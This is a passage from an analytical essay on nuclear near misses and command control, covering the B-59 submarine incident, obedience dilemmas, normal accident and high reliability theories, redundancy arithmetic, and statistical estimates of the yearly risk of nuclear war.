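In the popular version, the senior officers voted. National Geographic's *You and almost everyone you know owe your life to this man* (2016) says the rules required all three to consent and only Arkhipov refused, although it warns that the details are controversial. Orlov mentions a consultation but no vote. Drent found that the two main books on the submarines disagree about the rules. One says the nuclear torpedo required a special order from the defence minister, while the other, which Drent finds less credible, says captains had oral permission to use it if the Americans attacked. The Archive also reports oral instructions, which applied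 if an attack had holed the submarine.

If Savitsky needed the minister's order, firing without it would have been disobedience. If the oral instructions were real, he was allowed to fire once the hull was breached, and he might have stretched that permission to cover an attack that had not breached it.

### Disobedience in both directions

Savitsky's decision to surface is much better documented than his torpedo order, and it too broke the rules. Glaeser notes that Soviet submarine commanders had strict orders never to let anyone force them to the surface. Obeying would have meant staying submerged with bad air and almost no power, near ships the crew thought were attacking. Savitsky had little practical choice, but by disobeying he gave both sides a chance to communicate.

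An American aircrew may also have disobeyed orders. McNamara had forbidden the use of live ammunition against Soviet vessels. Arkhipov said aircraft fired more than 300 shells near the submarine, but Gary Slaughter, a signaller on the Cony, remembered an aircraft dropping bright incendiary devices to take photographs. If Arkhipov's account is right, the airmen broke McNamara's order and nearly provoked the attack it was meant to prevent. The Cony's captain, William Morgan, then ordered the apology by lamp.

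Disobedience can also weaken control for years without a crisis. According to Katzenstein, the launch code for the Minuteman missiles was eight zeros for almost twenty years, contrary to a presidential order of 1962. If so, the air force had made the lock useless so that nothing would delay a launch. But the air force has denied the story, and Kennedy's order of June 1962 covered weapons in NATO countries rather than missiles in American silos.

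### Refusing a false order

The Soviet officers who ignored the false alert order of the mid-1970s are a clearer case of refusal. Podvig, relying on a book by the former Soviet officer Valery Yarynich, reports that the order went to every level of the missile force, from the central command post down to the divisions. Only one of about thirty command centres obeyed it, and that centre belonged to a division.

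Their refusal lowered the danger, because a sudden alert across the whole missile force might have alarmed the United States. It is weaker evidence of how the same officers would have treated a launch order. Wrongly ignoring an alert does fairly little harm, since headquarters can repeat the order, whereas refusing a genuine launch order might leave the country unable to retaliate.

One obedient centre in thirty is also cause for concern. If each centre independently had a one-in-thirty chance of obeying a false order, the chance that all thirty would reject it would be (29/30)³⁰, or about 36 per cent, so at least one would obey in nearly two out of three such incidents. That rate would have been intolerable if each centre could have launched on its own.

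A more dramatic refusal may have taken place on Okinawa during the missile crisis. Glaeser writes that an American missile crew there "appears to have received" a launch order on 27 October. The local commander noticed that the alert level had not been raised to DEFCON 1, as it should have been before a launch. He asked his superiors to confirm the order, and they withdrew it. In some versions, he also threatened that anyone who tried to launch would be shot.

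The story became public only in 2015, mainly through the recollections of one former airman, and other veterans have disputed it. Historians have not agreed that it happened, so it is weak evidence. In the story, the commander sensibly checked the order against a separate sign of whether war had begun, much as an officer might check a satellite warning against radar.

### The obedience dilemma

The B-59 story became famous in 2002, when Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quoted him in its report on a conference in Havana. Katzenstein also cites Arkhipov as an example of timely human action that prevented an accidental war.

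The claim is partly right. On most accounts, Arkhipov helped to calm a captain who had a nuclear weapon and believed he was under attack. McNamara later said that no one should expect American forces to suffer a nuclear attack without responding with nuclear weapons. Even if the captain had fired the weapon, a general war would not have been certain, because the explosion would have been at sea and both leaders badly wanted to avoid such a war.

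The danger on B-59 also came from human judgement. Savitsky and Arkhipov had endured the same heat and noise but drew different conclusions. In Ketov's and Leonenko's accounts, Arkhipov had an advantage because he was still on the tower and could see the American signals. A signals officer stuck in a hatch and an apology from the Cony also helped avert the danger. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that bad communications and failing equipment may have led Soviet commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once, so the risk was not limited to one hot-tempered captain.

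A fairer test is what strict obedience would have produced. The Soviet deputies in Cuba would have held their fire, and the American pilot would have lived. If the torpedo needed the minister's permission, Savitsky would never have called for it. But the pilots in Wisconsin would have taken off for a war that had not begun, and a fault would have put about thirty Soviet command centres on alert. In these cases, judgement was most useful when subordinates used it to stop or delay an action and most dangerous when they used it to start one.

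Crews trained to obey instantly will therefore also obey a false order, but if commanders encourage crews to think for themselves, some may reject a genuine order or act without one. Katzenstein links Stanislav Petrov's independence to his civilian education, which made him less inclined than his colleagues to obey under all circumstances. The same independence might have been disastrous in someone in Savitsky's position.

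Coded locks ease the dilemma because a crew can still refuse to fire but cannot fire on its own. Neither B-59's torpedo nor the anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba had such a lock. But a lock is little help once a crew is able to fire, and Glaeser points out that the Soviet submarine crews were able to from the moment they left port.

Another remedy is to combine the judgements of several crews. Suppose each of five crews independently obeys 80 per cent of genuine orders and 20 per cent of false ones, and a launch requires at least *k* of them to obey. If *q* is the chance that one crew obeys, the chance of a launch is the sum, over *j* from *k* to 5, of C(5, *j*) *q*ʲ(1 − *q*)⁵⁻ʲ, where C(5, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* crews out of five.

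| Votes needed (illustrative figures) | Launch on a genuine order | Launch on a false order |
|---|---|---|
| One crew, deciding alone | 80% | 20% |
| One of five | over 99.9% | 67% |
| Two of five | 99.3% | 26% |
| Three of five | 94% | 6% |
| Four of five | 74% | 0.7% |

Under a majority rule, five sceptical crews are more likely than one to carry out a genuine order and less likely to carry out a false one. The American rule requires only two votes out of five to launch, so under these assumptions a false order would succeed slightly more often than with a single crew. As with launch keys, the benefit of extra crews shrinks if one forged message can deceive them all.

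The captain of a submarine out of contact can get a second opinion only from someone on board. Arkhipov, whose rank gave his advice weight, was aboard B-59 because the brigade had spread its staff officers among the four boats for the voyage.

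## Whether accidents in complex organisations are inevitable

Arkhipov restrained a frightened captain aboard B-59, but nobody had put him there for that purpose. A better organisation might provide such protection deliberately, and since the 1980s two schools of sociologists have disagreed about how far that can work. According to normal accident theory, some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. According to high reliability theory, a well-run organisation can operate hazardous technology for long periods with very few accidents.

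### The case for inevitability

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984) is the main statement of normal accident theory. Perrow, an American sociologist, had earlier written a position paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. Every large system has failures. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings all go wrong at times, and no amount of care prevents this completely.
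2. Some systems have interactive complexity, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. Two or more small failures can then combine into something that operators cannot at first understand.
3. Some systems have tight coupling, meaning that a failure spreads quickly and operators can neither pause the process nor isolate the faulty part.
4. In a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine and spread before anyone can stop them. Perrow calls the result a system accident, or normal accident.
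5. Extra safeguards do not remove the danger, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest.
6. Better management does not remove it either. Complexity requires people on the spot to be free to work out what is wrong, while tight coupling requires them to follow central instructions at once.
7. Accidents are therefore inevitable in such systems. If an accident could be catastrophic and nobody can redesign the system, society should abandon it.

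A fire on the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis shows how small failures combine. Near New Orleans the ship scraped a sunken wreck that some charts had put in the wrong place. The scrape opened the hull where an oil tank met the pump room. The heat there thinned the oil, which leaked past a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew sprayed water on the fire, which spread the oil. Later a trained fire crew opened a door, met a series of explosions and gave up on that part of the ship, believing that the oil was producing explosive gas. The explosions had actually come from three small, nearly empty gas tanks, sensibly stored behind the door, which had burst in the heat.

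A tightly coupled process usually leaves operators little time and few alternatives. The steps must follow in a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and spare supplies and people are scarce. Operators can rely only on safeguards designed in advance. In a loosely coupled process, they can wait, improvise or try another route. Launch on warning couples the missiles tightly to the sensors, while riding out an attack before retaliating loosens that coupling.

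Perrow placed whole industries on a chart according to these two properties. He called interactions "linear" if they follow a planned or visible sequence.

| | Mostly linear interactions | More complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, power grids, rail and sea transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, nuclear weapons, military early warning |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | Mining, universities, research firms, welfare agencies |

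"Normal" does not mean frequent in this theory. Perrow compares a system accident to death, which is normal although each person dies only once.

The conflict between the two styles of management is a more general form of the obedience dilemma. In Perrow's view, an organisation can recognise that it needs both styles but cannot find a way to have both.

### Organisations that seldom fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and other researchers studied organisations that seemed to contradict this pessimism: two American aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and fire-fighting teams, where work was dangerous but catastrophes were rare. They did not assume that people are perfectly rational. Scott Sagan summarised their view as a belief that good organisations "can compensate for well-known human frailties" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, a post on the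 blog Understanding Society). Their theory has four conditions.

1. Leaders give safety a high priority, spend money on it and secure agreement throughout the organisation.
2. The organisation uses redundancy, which means that several people or devices cover each vital task. A reliable whole can then consist of unreliable parts.
3. People closest to a problem have the authority to deal with it, and a strong shared culture guides their decisions.
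4. The organisation learns from accidents and near misses, and uses simulations to discover failures it has not yet suffered.

The shared culture is the theory's answer to Perrow's conflict between central and local control. If an organisation recruits carefully and trains its members constantly, they come to share assumptions. Leaders can then leave decisions to them, because they will usually decide as the leaders would have. For example, the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier's deck can stop a landing, even though the ship has a strict chain of command. At least three people also control the setting of the arresting gear, the cables that catch an aircraft as it lands. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) adds that Weick and others later described such organisations as encouraging their members to worry about small failures,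 distrust simple explanations and defer to whoever knows most about the problem.

The American warning system fits this description in some ways. Its officers held daily conferences, which gave them constant practice in judging false signals. Even Perrow thought the staff had probably learned to respond well from so many warnings, and he gave the false alarm of November 1979 as an example.

### A test on American nuclear forces

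Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), used formerly classified archives to test the two theories. American nuclear forces were a hard test for normal accident theory because they seemed likely to fit high reliability theory. Political leaders dreaded an accidental war, and the armed forces had money for backup systems and trained disciplined personnel on bases relatively isolated from civilian life. No accident had ever caused a nuclear detonation.

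| Question | Prediction of high reliability theory | Prediction of normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if leaders put safety first? | The rest of the organisation follows | Readiness and other goals still compete with safety |
| What do backups do? | They make up for failures elsewhere | They add complexity, hide faults and encourage risks |
| Can people on the spot be trusted to decide? | Yes, if they share a strong culture | Only at the cost of the central control that tight coupling requires |
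| Does practice prepare people? | Constant training keeps them ready | Nobody can rehearse a failure that nobody has imagined |
| Do organisations learn from trouble? | Yes, by trial, error and simulation | Blame and poor reporting get in the way |

Sagan first thought that the chance of a serious nuclear accident was remote and that redundancy gave adequate protection, but he changed his mind after studying the archives. The test launch at Vandenberg had gone ahead even though leaders wanted to avoid provocation, the sabotage alarm at Duluth had almost sent pilots in Wisconsin to war, and the bomber meant to guard against a false alarm at Thule could have caused one. He concluded that normal accident theory explained this record better, and that some of these incidents had ended safely because of luck or one person's good sense.

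A high reliability theorist could answer that the officer who drove onto the runway in Wisconsin did what the theory recommends, since local authority is supposed to let individuals use their good sense. But nobody had designed that protection, and it would have failed if the officer had been delayed by a few minutes. The evidence is stronger against the claim that backups are dependable than against the claim that trained people can rescue a failing system. Because Sagan was searching the archives for trouble, his cases cannot show how often it arose.

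His most important addition concerned learning. In a conference abstract with the same title, *Limits of safety* (1995), he argued that members of nuclear organisations have parochial interests that restrict what they learn from accidents and near-accidents. An officer who reports a mistake may damage his career, and a command that admits a flaw in a programme may lose money or status. Blaming one operator is often easier than questioning the design. Secrecy prevents other units from hearing about the problem. Sagan also warned that strict discipline can make people loyal in ways that lead them to hide failures. He predicted even greater risks of nuclear accidents in countries just beginning to build arsenals.

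Some of the record supports him. Captain Maultsby's unit recorded his stray flight as a success, and test data caused false warnings in both 1962 and 1979. An organisation that learned well would have had a firm rule separating tests from live warnings, even though the computers had changed in between. NORAD separated the two after the 1979 alarm, which had reached the newspapers and Congress. So nuclear organisations can learn, though perhaps more readily when outsiders are watching.

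Civil aviation found a way to weaken the incentive to hide mistakes. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a confusing map and reports from air traffic control. Investigators found that United Airlines had already warned its pilots of the hazard through an internal reporting scheme. Perrow describes a national scheme that began in 1975, supervised by NASA instead of the aviation regulator. Pilots and controllers who reported incidents received immunity except in extreme cases. They sent in more than 4,000 reports a year, which staff made public after removing identifying details. A nuclear force could offer the same immunity, but it would find publishing the reports much harder.

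### What a second safeguard is worth

The disagreement over redundancy depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose a safeguard fails once in 1,000 uses. If a second safeguard is equally good and fails independently, both will fail together once in a million uses (1,000 × 1,000). Engineers would have to improve a single safeguard a thousandfold to get the same result.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables both. This is a common-mode failure, and it happens once in 10,000 uses. Independent failures still coincide occasionally, but they add very little. In general, if *p* is the chance that one safeguard fails and *b* is the share of its failures with a common cause, the chance that both fail is

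*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)²

If *p* is 0.001 and *b* is 0.1, the total is about 0.0001, a hundred times the figure for independent safeguards. The next table adds a third safeguard, assuming that a shared cause disables all of them.

| Safeguards (illustrative figures) | No shared causes | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
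| Two | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| Three | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

When a tenth of failures have a common cause, a third safeguard adds almost no protection. The organisation would do better to look for what the safeguards share, such as a power supply, a maintenance crew or a mistaken belief. At Minot in 2007, every check on the warheads failed because the people responsible shared one assumption, and another person who held it would probably have missed the warheads too.

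Backups can also encourage risk-taking. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals (O-rings) at each critical joint. Leveson and colleagues point out that managers approved the fatal cold-weather launch in 1986 partly because they trusted the second seal to hold if the first failed. But the failure of the first seal caused the second to fail.

Safeguards sometimes cause accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The false alarms of June 1980 also began with a safeguard, the messages NORAD sent to check its communication lines.

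In the right-hand column of the table, a third safeguard prevents fewer than one accident per million uses. If it caused an accident more often than about once in 1.2 million uses, the system would be safer without it. Perrow's suspicion of added safeguards is therefore reasonable where common causes of failure are frequent, but much less so where engineers can make the safeguards work in different ways, as with heat-sensing satellites and radars.

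### What would count against either theory

The claim that an accident is inevitable is hard to refute if it has no time limit. An accident seems to confirm it, and a century without one may only mean that the accident has yet to come. If the chance of an accident is the same each year, *p*, then the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as *n* grows for any *p* above zero. With an annual risk of 1 per cent, an accident becomes more likely than not after 69 years, and with 0.1 per cent, after 693 years. An accident is "inevitable" at either level of risk, but the two levels call for very different policies.

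Even in the long run, an accident is certain only if the risk doesn't fall quickly enough. Suppose the annual risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by a twentieth of its value each year as the organisation improves. The chance that an accident ever happens is then only about 18 per cent, however long the system runs. If improvement stops and the risk settles at any fixed level above zero, an accident is again certain in the long run. Much of the dispute over inevitability is therefore about whether organisations keep learning, so Sagan's evidence that secrecy and self-interest obstruct learning is more damaging to the optimistic view than another close call would be.

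Another objection is that the feared accidents have not occurred. Leveson and colleagues note that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, although Perrow classed such weapons as complex and tightly coupled systems. There has been no accidental nuclear war either. Perrow can reply that system accidents are rare, but how reassuring the record is depends on how many accidents a dangerous system should have produced by now.

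Leveson and colleagues also compare whole industries. Commercial aircraft are in the supposedly dangerous corner of Perrow's chart but have a remarkably low accident rate, while mining is elsewhere on the chart and has always been dangerous. Their other example, chemical plants, fails because they treat the plants as part of manufacturing, which Perrow rated as safe, but his chart lists them separately among the complex and tightly coupled systems. Mining is not a clear counterexample either, since Perrow examined several fatal mining accidents and found that none was a system accident.

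Perrow admitted a more basic weakness of the chart in a footnote. He may have judged how complex or tightly coupled some systems were partly from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. If so, the chart cannot explain why those systems have accidents. He said a proper test would need stricter definitions and systems he had not examined.

The theory may also explain very few disasters. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that it covers only a small category of accidents and that its concepts are too vague to show which ones belong. Perrow's later writing supports the complaint about scope. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he recalls that in 1984 he expected a major nuclear plant disaster within ten years. Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, but he says neither was a normal accident, which requires that everyone has tried hard to be safe. At Fukushima,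 for instance, the operating company had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. His correct forecast is therefore not evidence for his theory.

High reliability theory is just as hard to test. Roberts proposed counting the times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the count is in the tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost every hazardous organisation would qualify, because one can imagine a failure at nearly every second of the day. They prefer to compare accident rates for a given activity over a given period, and by that measure landing on an aircraft carrier is fairly dangerous.

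Studying organisations chosen for their good records also cannot show that their habits produced those records. Leveson and colleagues think the organisations had an easier task than their admirers supposed. Air traffic controllers deliberately loosen the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. On the carriers, the researchers watched peacetime exercises, which officers could delay in bad weather with little consequence. Both kinds of organisation also used stable technology that their members understood almost completely. These cases therefore fit Perrow's view that loose coupling makes a system safer, and they provide little evidence about a nuclear force in a crisis.

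### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues also argue that both schools confuse reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that a part meets its specification for a given time under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A system can have a high calculated reliability and still be unsafe. Engineers calculated, for example, that nuclear plants of Chernobyl's design would run for an average of 10,000 years between failures.

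The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft, shows how an accident can happen even when nothing breaks. As the craft descended, its legs unfolded and produced a brief false signal in the sensors meant to detect the ground. Engineers knew that such signals were normal, but the software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. Leveson and colleagues attribute the crash to designers who had overlooked how the legs and the software would affect each other.

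The Atlas launch of October 1962 could have led to an accident even though the equipment and the crews all did what they were supposed to do. A backup missile or a better-trained crew would therefore have made no difference. Perrow's theory fits this case awkwardly because he defines an accident as the result of failures, although his account of unforeseen interactions comes close to explaining it. High reliability theory fits it worse, since an organisation whose members all did their jobs perfectly would still have launched the missile.

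Safety and combat readiness can conflict. Slower landings and a ban on bad-weather flying would make an aircraft carrier safer but leave its pilots poorly prepared for combat. With nuclear weapons, this conflict is called the always/never dilemma, because the weapons must always work when their use is ordered and never detonate by accident or without authorisation.

### Safety as a control problem

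Leveson and colleagues propose an alternative called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes). It starts from a set of constraints that the system must never violate, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. In STAMP, accidents result from inadequate enforcement of these constraints, whether or not a part has failed. Regulations, training, budgets and customs count as forms of control, as orders do, because they all influence what people do.

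The system forms a hierarchy in which each level controls the one below. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, sends instructions down and receives feedback about their effects. It also needs a model of the state the process is in. The lander's software had a false model, in which the craft was already on the ground. NORAD's officers lacked feedback in June 1980, when they could not see what their equipment was sending. Perrow saw the same fault at Three Mile Island, where operators knew what command the automatic system had sent to a valve but not what the valve had done.

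Analysts who use Leveson's approach list the instructions each controller can give and ask how each instruction could be dangerous. They sort these dangers into four kinds, which past nuclear incidents can illustrate.

| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone fails to give a necessary instruction | Nobody cancelled the polar U-2 flights when the Cuban crisis began |
| Someone gives an instruction that creates danger | A base in Wisconsin rang the bell for war after a sentry had shot at a bear |
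| An instruction comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | In June 1980 word that there was no threat did not stop the Pacific Command's airborne command post from taking off |
| Someone stops an action too soon or continues it too long | SAC kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air after the crash in Spain in 1966, until another crashed in Greenland in 1968 |

The same questions apply to a launch order. Failing to give the order after a real attack would be a loss of positive control, while giving it on a false alarm would be inadvertent use. Giving it before anyone has confirmed an attack would be a mistake of timing, even if the attack proved real. An analyst who considers only equipment failure would miss most of these dangers.

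The approach also addresses the conflict between central and local authority more precisely. A sailor on a carrier's deck may stop a landing but may not order one. This local authority is safe because the sailor can only make the aircraft fly round again. At a busy airport, however, breaking off a landing can be dangerous, because the aircraft may cross the path of another taking off. The pilot cannot see all the traffic, so Leveson and colleagues would change the runways or procedures instead of relying on the pilot's judgement. Letting a launch crew refuse to fire but not fire alone follows the same principle, although no option is safe in every respect for a crew under real attack.

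Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that redundancy often improves safety less than expected, but they reject his conclusion because designers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, loosen its coupling or make a wrong connection physically impossible. NORAD's new format for its test messages, for example, removed a hazard without adding a backup. Designers also don't have to foresee every cause of an accident. Dulac and colleagues observe that a ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody has predicted everything that might sink it.

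The evidence that the method works in practice is still limited. The researchers applied it to NASA's plans for returning people to the Moon. In their own model, trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because of the extra rework, and badly harmed safety. Early attention to safety improved both the schedule and the budget. These modelled results do not show that organisations using STAMP have fewer accidents. An analyst must also think of an interaction before asking how to control it, and Perrow argues that nobody will think of some interactions.

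Leveson and colleagues admire the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which exists to keep submarines from flooding. In its first 45 years, no submarine was lost because its hull gave way. The navy seldom had to choose between safety and the mission, because a flooded submarine cannot carry out its mission. NASA was in a harder position before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, when it was under pressure to meet a construction deadline and gave employees screensavers that counted down the seconds to it.

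Perrow and his engineering critics disagree less about remedies than about whether accidents are inevitable. Perrow also favours dividing a system into separate modules so that a failure in one cannot bring down the rest, and he would abandon only dangerous systems that nobody can divide this way. They still disagree about how many such systems there are. Nuclear forces are a hard case because an enemy partly determines how fast they must act. A government can loosen the coupling by planning to ride out an attack, but it must then accept losing missiles or spend more money. Dulac and colleagues call such choices "trans-scientific", a term they take from the physicist Alvin Weinberg, because engineers can estimate the risks but cannot say how much risk a society should accept.

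## What near misses and a clean record can prove

A society needs some idea of how large the nuclear risk is before it can decide how much to accept. Insurers estimate the risk of car crashes by counting crashes, but there has never been an accidental nuclear war. The evidence consists of near misses, which are events that could have led to catastrophe if other safeguards had also failed, and many years in which nothing worse happened.

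### Two readings of the same near misses

Pessimists think the number of near misses shows that control is fragile. Sagan read the Cuban cases this way because luck or one person's good sense had ended several of them. By the same reasoning, if rival powers keep having crises, one crisis will eventually include an accident that nobody contains. Optimists reply that every near miss ended safely, so the safeguards work.

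Both conclusions depend on how many safeguards remained when the error was discovered and whether they could have failed together. Suppose there have been ten near misses, and each remaining safeguard fails one time in ten.

| Safeguards left (illustrative figures) | Chance that one near miss ends in disaster | Chance that all ten end safely |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 35% |
| Two, independent | 1% | 90% |
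| Three, independent | 0.1% | 99% |
| Three, with a tenth of failures shared | 1.1% | 90% |

Ten safe endings out of ten would not be surprising in any of these cases. At 95 per cent confidence, they rule out only a failure rate above 26 per cent. An optimist therefore has to show that several independent safeguards remained, and a pessimist has to show that few remained or that they shared a weakness. In November 1979 officers could still check the radars and the raw satellite data, and nobody had yet called the president. On B-59, by the most alarming accounts, the men around the captain were almost the only safeguard left against his firing the torpedo.

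A crisis may also remove safeguards that exist in quiet times. The *Appendix and Supplement* to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's (2013) paper on inadvertent war quotes Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD judged whether an attack was under way. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, which was the general estimate of how likely an attack was. Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a severe crisis the intelligence would already be positive, so a false signal from one faulty sensor could be enough. NORAD also feared sabotage and was prepared in a crisis to count a sensor's unexplained silence as a sign of attack. A false alarm that officers caught in a quiet year is therefore weak evidence that they would catch the same alarm in a crisis.

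### What 77 clean years rule out

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so rival states have had nuclear weapons for 77 years without a nuclear war. If the chance of war is *p* every year and the years are independent, the chance of no war in *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject a value of *p* if it would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. For a clean record of 77 years, they would reject any value above about 3.8 per cent a year.

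| Yearly risk | Chance of 77 years without a war | Chance of a war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 98% |
| 10% | 0.03% | over 99.99% |

The record is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10 per cent, but a risk of 1 per cent would produce a clean record this long nearly half the time. Such a record is only twice as likely if the risk is 0.1 per cent as it is if the risk is 1 per cent. Lowering the upper limit from 3.8 to 1 per cent would take about 300 clean years in all, and reaching 0.1 per cent would take nearly 3,000.

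The risk of war has certainly varied from year to year, so a clean record is evidence about the total risk over the whole period but weak evidence about any particular year. *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020) recounts that Kennedy, according to his speechwriter, put the odds of war over Cuba "somewhere between one out of three and even". Suppose the true figure was one in three, and the risk was 0.1 per cent in each of the other 76 years. The chance of no war in all 77 years would still be about 62 per cent, so a clean 77-year record cannot show that another such crisis would be safe. A long quiet period may even raise the risk, because organisations tend to cut corners and lose funding when the danger seems remote.

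### The outcome nobody could have studied

Survivors will always find that no nuclear war has killed everyone, whether the risk was high or low, so some people conclude that their survival is no evidence about the risk. A well-known counterexample is a prisoner who survives a large firing squad unhurt. He could not have observed his own death, but he may reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, because his survival is much more likely if they did. By the same reasoning, our survival is some evidence that the risk of such a war was low. Philosophers still disagree about which argument is right.

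The disagreement matters less for nuclear weapons than it might seem, because most nuclear accidents would leave witnesses. If a bomb had exploded at an American base, or a crew had fired one missile without orders, historians would know. Even a full-scale war, which Hellman expects to kill more than a billion people, could leave billions alive.

Even if only one full-scale war in a hundred left anyone able to study the record, 77 clean years would still be strong evidence against a very high risk. If the yearly risk were 10 per cent, people able to study the record would find it clean only about 3 per cent of the time. The survivors' problem at most weakens the evidence for safety, and does not show that the risk was high.

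### A model of war on a false alarm

Another approach is to divide the path to war into steps and estimate each one. Barrett and colleagues did this for inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, multiplying the yearly number of false alarms by the chance that an alarm reaches the leaders and the chance that the leaders then launch. If the result is *x* wars a year, the chance of a war within a year is 1 − e⁻ˣ. Because most of the inputs are uncertain, they used a computer to draw 10,000 sets of values from plausible ranges.

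| Input | Values | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis in a year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | Hellman's count of crises over 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Alarms over a possible threat | 43 to 255 a year | American figures, 1977–1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences | None or two a year | American figures, 1977–1983 |
| Average time to resolve an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes | Earlier studies |
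| Chance that leaders launch on a convincing false alarm in quiet times | 0 to 100%, averaging 33% | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
| The same chance in a crisis | 0 to 100%, averaging 50% | No cases |

In the model, a lower-level alarm can reach the leaders during a crisis if officers do not resolve it in time. If resolving an alarm takes *y* minutes on average and *w* minutes are available, the chance that it is still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−*w*/*y*). For an American warning of land-based missiles in a crisis, the most likely value of *w* is about 20 minutes. If *y* is 3.5 minutes, only 0.3 per cent of alarms would still be unresolved by then. For submarine-launched missiles, the most likely value of *w* is 3.25 minutes, and about 40 per cent of alarms would still be unresolved. Russia might have effectively no time to judge a warning of submarine-launched missiles.

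In a June 2013 preprint of the paper, Barrett and colleagues estimate the yearly risk under two assumptions. If leaders might launch on a false alarm even in quiet times, the mean is 2 per cent and the median 0.9 per cent, with 90 per cent of the estimates between 0.02 and 7 per cent. If they would launch only during a crisis, the mean is 1 per cent and the median 0.3 per cent, with 90 per cent of the estimates between 0.001 and 5 per cent, a 5,000-fold range.

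The authors trace much of the spread to a few uncertain inputs: the time available to decide, the yearly number of threat assessment conferences, whether an apparent attack comes from land-based or submarine missiles, and the chance that leaders launch. There is little evidence about the chance of a launch, because no leader has ever launched on a false alarm and the authors know of only one case in which a leader explicitly considered it. Their formula for events that have never happened gives an average probability of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* opportunities, which is a half with no opportunities and a third after one. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used his briefcase during the 1995 alarm, the one case they count. If the authors had dropped it, their average chance of a launch in quiet times would have risen from a third to a half, even though the history would have become less frightening. These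 figures mostly reflect a lack of evidence, so they are a poor guide to how leaders would behave.

In the model, a near miss also counts both as a sign of danger and as a success for the safeguards. Halving the number of false alarms therefore reduces the estimated risk by less than half, because fewer past alarms provide less evidence that officers will stop the next one. Counting near misses both ways is reasonable, but the balance between the two depends on the model's assumptions.

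The model also treats Soviet and Russian procedures as equivalent to American ones. If Podvig is right that Moscow would normally wait for nuclear explosions before launching, much of the Russian share of the risk disappears. But Barrett and colleagues note that they left out many possible failures, so the true risk could be higher than they estimate. They checked their results against the 37 years since 1975, when they assume the current procedures began. A clean record of that length sets an upper limit of 8 per cent a year, well above their mean estimates, but they accept that many readers would find this limit too loose to be a useful test.

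Their comparisons between policies are more trustworthy than their estimates of total risk, since many of the doubtful inputs affect both policies being compared. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. If both secretly lowered their alert level half the time, it would fall to 0.5 per cent.

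### Hellman's one per cent

Hellman, a professor at Stanford University, puts the risk of a full-scale nuclear war from any cause at about 1 per cent a year, meaning roughly 0.3 to 3 per cent. He rules out 10 per cent because the chance of surviving 60 years would then have been less than one in 500. A risk of 0.1 per cent seems too low to him because current policies could then continue for about 1,000 years before a war. That leaves 1 per cent as the nearest power of ten.

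Hellman's case against 10 per cent is sound, but his case against 0.1 per cent rests on intuition. He supports it with an informal poll of about 1,000 people, most of whom agreed with him. None of them could have learned from experience how often nuclear wars happen, and the clean record slightly favours 0.1 per cent. Barrett and colleagues also object that his estimate of how often crises occur comes mostly from the Cold War and is probably too high for later decades. Their median estimate for inadvertent war is close to his 1 per cent, but it only weakly confirms his figure because they used his crisis rate as an input.

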